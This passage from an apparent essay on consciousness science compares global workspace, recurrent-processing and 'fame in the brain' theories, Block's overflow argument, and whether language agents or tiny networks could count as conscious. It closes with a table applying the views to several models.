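Lamme prefers the first answer because he attributes activity in frontal and parietal areas to attention, which he thinks selects among experiences that already exist. The weak frontal activity in studies that don't ask participants for reports fits this view, although workspace theorists can explain it too.

Zeki's view conflicts with Lamme's as well. In Riddoch syndrome, people are conscious of fast movement in a part of the visual field where they are otherwise blind. Lo and Zeki take this as evidence that signals returning from V5 to V1 aren't required for consciousness of motion. Lamme could answer that V5 still exchanges signals with other areas, so the syndrome is evidence only against a special role for V1.

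Aleksander's theory is closest to Zeki's and Lamme's. He locates conscious content in the areas that depict, wherever else their signals go. Unlike them, he also requires locking. Lamme requires feedback for all seeing, while Aleksander needs re-entry mainly for imagination. Aleksander also claims less than Zeki and Lamme do, since he doesn't regard his mechanisms as sufficient for consciousness.

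The asynchrony is a problem for his account of how scattered activity depicts one scene, because locking ties attributes to the same place without ensuring that they come from the same moment. Suppose a colour cell and a motion cell are both locked to 13 degrees to the right. Just after the pattern changes, the colour cell may already indicate green while the motion cell still indicates rising.

### Whether experience overflows access

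Ned Block's best-known argument against equating experience with access relies on Sperling's experiment. People shown twelve characters could report only about 4.5 of them, but when a later cue told them which row to report, their answers showed that about ten were still retrievable. People also tend to say that they saw all the characters. Block concludes that they experienced the specific shapes of nearly all the characters at once but had access to only about four. On his view, experience overflows access, and much of what people see is never broadcast.

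The argument depends on what "access" means. Someone with £10 can afford any one of three books that cost £8 each, but not all three. Similarly, each row in Sperling's experiment was available to be reported, but the three rows together were not. If access requires only that each content be available, Sperling's results don't show experience without access. They are a problem for theories on which a content must have entered the workspace to be conscious, because the uncued rows apparently never did.

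Shanahan and Baars reply that Block relies on an outdated and imprecise concept of access and confuses the global workspace with working memory. The workspace makes information available immediately, while working memory holds a few items for later use. The limit of about four items might therefore apply only to what people retain. All twelve letters could have been broadcast while on the screen, with most lost before people could name them. Connor and Shanahan's spiking network loses patterns in a similar way once their source stops.

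This reply weakens Block's argument, but it doesn't show that the brain broadcast all twelve letters. Shanahan's earlier explanation was that the brain broadcast only part of the detail. Carruthers can't use the reply, because he treats the workspace and working memory as the same thing. He says instead that people are conscious of the gist of the display and of a few individual letters. In his view, the other letters remain in an unconscious, fragile memory, and a cue can direct attention to them, making them conscious.

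Block and Carruthers can therefore agree on the numbers and on the fragile memory, and disagree only about whether its contents are conscious before the cue. Introspection is a poor way to decide this. Schwitzgebel compares it to opening a refrigerator to check whether the light is always on, when opening the door is what turns it on. People who check whether they can feel their feet in their shoes may produce the feeling by checking, which would make experience seem richer than it is. But people who deny that they feel their feet all day may fail to notice or remember the feeling, and so underestimate their experience.

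### Fame by degrees

Dehaene, Carruthers and Block mostly treat a content as either conscious or not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls consciousness "fame in the brain", which suggests that it is a matter of degree. As Schwitzgebel describes Dennett's view, many processes compete without any single workspace, and a content may influence some of them without being available to others. Dehaene and Naccache also use the phrase, to describe global broadcasting, but they think a content is either in the workspace or not, though its intensity can vary.

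Schwitzgebel thinks the choice between these views depends on how common partial fame is. One example is the visual illusions that affect what people report but not how they grasp objects. People also adjust their posture using many kinds of information that they can't fully report. Skilled movement in sport may be another case. If such cases are typical, there is no clear line between content that is in the workspace and content that is outside it.

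A workspace theorist can reply that these cases are exceptions, that specialised processes sometimes communicate unconsciously, or that people's reports of their experience are incomplete. The theorist can also point out that ignition is abrupt, but how abruptly activity rises doesn't show how far it spreads. In the macaque simulation, about 17 of the 40 areas could stay active after a stimulus. With weaker long-range connections, the same kind of switch might involve ten areas, or five, and the equations for ignition don't determine how many would be enough for consciousness.

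Carruthers rejects Dennett's comparison of consciousness to fame because fame comes in degrees and, he thinks, phenomenal consciousness does not. In *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), he accepts that a person can be barely awake, or can just make out an indeterminate shape in the mist, but he holds that it is still definitely like something to see that shape. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2019 book argues that workspace theory can account for this lack of degrees because contents enter the human workspace in a single step.

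Workspace theory is harder to apply to other animals, whose brains may broadcast to fewer processes than ours or to different ones. Carruthers concludes that if the theory is correct and fully reduces consciousness to broadcasting, there are no substantive facts to discover about whether animals are phenomenally conscious. In *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch accuses him of a double standard. We ordinarily assume both that consciousness doesn't come in degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. Carruthers expects science to overturn the second assumption but treats the first as beyond challenge. If science can revise one, it could presumably revise the other, and Dennett's view would again be a serious option. Birch also thinks consciousness could depend on some core broadcast mechanism that an animal either has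 or lacks.

### Language agents and five-neuron networks

If broadcasting is enough for consciousness, it should be possible to build a conscious system by building a broadcaster. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this would now be easy. They interpret workspace theory as requiring four things for phenomenal consciousness:

1. The system has modules that work in parallel.
2. Their representations compete to enter a workspace, and both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence which ones win.
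3. The workspace maintains the representations and works on them, partly to make them more coherent.
4. It broadcasts the results to sufficiently many modules.

They arrive at this list partly by imagining changes to a conscious system and asking whether it would stop being conscious. Someone whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would surely be conscious of more, so the list doesn't require a small workspace. Adding a module that sends information to the workspace but gets none back shouldn't make anyone unconscious, so the list doesn't require broadcasting to every module. They also imagine someone who loses visual consciousness but keeps the vaguer experience of having a thought or knowing something. They judge that this person would still be conscious, so they drop the requirement of rich perceptual content. Carruthers would presumably disagree, unless some sensory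 imagery came with the thoughts.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the list to *language agents*, programs that store their beliefs, plans and observations as sentences and use a language model to process them. Their example is the group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Those agents put everything into a single record, so nothing has to compete to get in, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that they aren't conscious. But they describe a simple change to the design. One module would handle perception, another beliefs, and a third desires and plans. A function would repeatedly choose 50 items to enter a central workspace: the 10 most striking observations, and 40 beliefs and desires ranked by importance, recency and relevance to the situation. The workspace would then send its results back to the modules for beliefs and plans.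 They say such an agent would be phenomenally conscious if workspace theory is true.

They add that the agent could either caption each image and think entirely in words, or let the image itself enter the workspace. Their four conditions apply equally to both designs. On Carruthers's view the difference matters a great deal, because a caption like "a red cup on the left" puts only concepts into the workspace.

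One worry is that far simpler systems might also meet the four conditions. Michael Herzog and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that a network of about ten neurons can distinguish local from global processing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a five-neuron version. Two sensory neurons respond to different inputs and feed a third, which controls ignition. A fourth does the processing and sends its output both to a fifth, which moves a robotic limb, and back to the two sensory neurons. With a few more neurons, the network might meet all four conditions, yet hardly anyone would believe it was conscious.

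Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that most theories that define consciousness by function face this problem, because a good theory is simple, and even tiny networks can easily satisfy simple conditions. Lamme's hypothesis faces it at least as much, since a few cells in two layers can send signals back and forth. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that the objection assumes some further necessary condition that tiny networks lack, perhaps the ability to think, agency, or a point of view that separates changes the system causes from changes it doesn't. They argue that language agents either have these features already or could easily acquire them, while a five-neuron network plausibly has none.

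This defence of language agents is reasonable, but it requires a large concession. If X is necessary, the four conditions aren't sufficient, and the case for a conscious language agent depends on X, which workspace theory doesn't address. If the four conditions are sufficient, a slightly larger version of the five-neuron network is conscious.

### Cautious and ambitious readings

Birch's *The search for invertebrate consciousness* explains that global workspace theory leaves open whether content must be broadcast to be conscious, because the theory can be interpreted in two ways. On the cautious interpretation, it describes which mental representations are conscious in healthy adult humans who can report their experiences, and has no implications for anything else. On the ambitious interpretation, a global broadcast mechanism is evidence of consciousness wherever it occurs.

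The experiments support the cautious interpretation much better than the ambitious one, which needs an account of which parts of the human system matter. Someone who lost the power of speech would still have a broadcast network, but Birch asks what would happen if they also lost the ability to think about other minds, and then further abilities. Very simple robots would be conscious if any network of receivers counted, while no nonhuman animal would be if the full human set were necessary. To decide on a requirement between these extremes, researchers would already have to know which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious, which is what they hoped to learn from the theory.

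Researchers who compare conscious and unconscious states in people can also overlook conditions that all the states share. Similarly, someone comparing the lit and unlit lamps in a house would find the switches but might miss the electricity supply. Butlin and colleagues suggest that living cells, or modules for sensing and controlling a body, could be such background conditions. A particular format of representation could be another, in which case a system that broadcast only labels might lack something essential to consciousness.

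### What the views imply for the models

The table shows what would probably count as conscious under each view in four of the models. This assumes that the ambitious interpretation is correct and that nothing about a computer rules out consciousness.

| | Dehaene: any broadcast content | Carruthers: fine-grained broadcast content | Lamme: content in recurrent processing | Dennett: content in proportion to its influence |
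|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander's kernel | Not the depiction, which reaches only memory | Not the depiction | The depiction, if feedback sustains it | The depiction, slightly |
| Blink simulation | An ignited target, once it had receivers | Nothing, because the targets have no detail | A target that gets feedback | Very little, without receivers |
| Shanahan's 2006 robot | The image in the workspace | The same image | The same image, which takes part in a loop | The image, more so as more areas take it up |
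| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The contents of the J-space | Nothing found so far, since the known contents are word-like | Nothing within a single pass | Countries more than numbers, judging by the swaps |

Zeki's view would count more activity as conscious than any of these. In the blink simulation, even a missed target activates its own areas at the two lowest levels, and on Zeki's view that activity might be conscious if it occurred in a brain.

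The views would also disagree about what happened if an engineer added modules for speech, planning and long-term memory to Aleksander's kernel and let them all read the depiction of the cup, without altering the module that depicts it. For Dehaene, the kernel could become conscious of the cup only then, and only if the depiction also won the competition for the workspace. For Dennett, the kernel would become a little more conscious of the cup with each added module. For Lamme and Aleksander, the additions would not affect whether the depiction was conscious. The kernel could mention the cup only once it had the speech module, so its reports could not show whether it had been conscious of the cup before.
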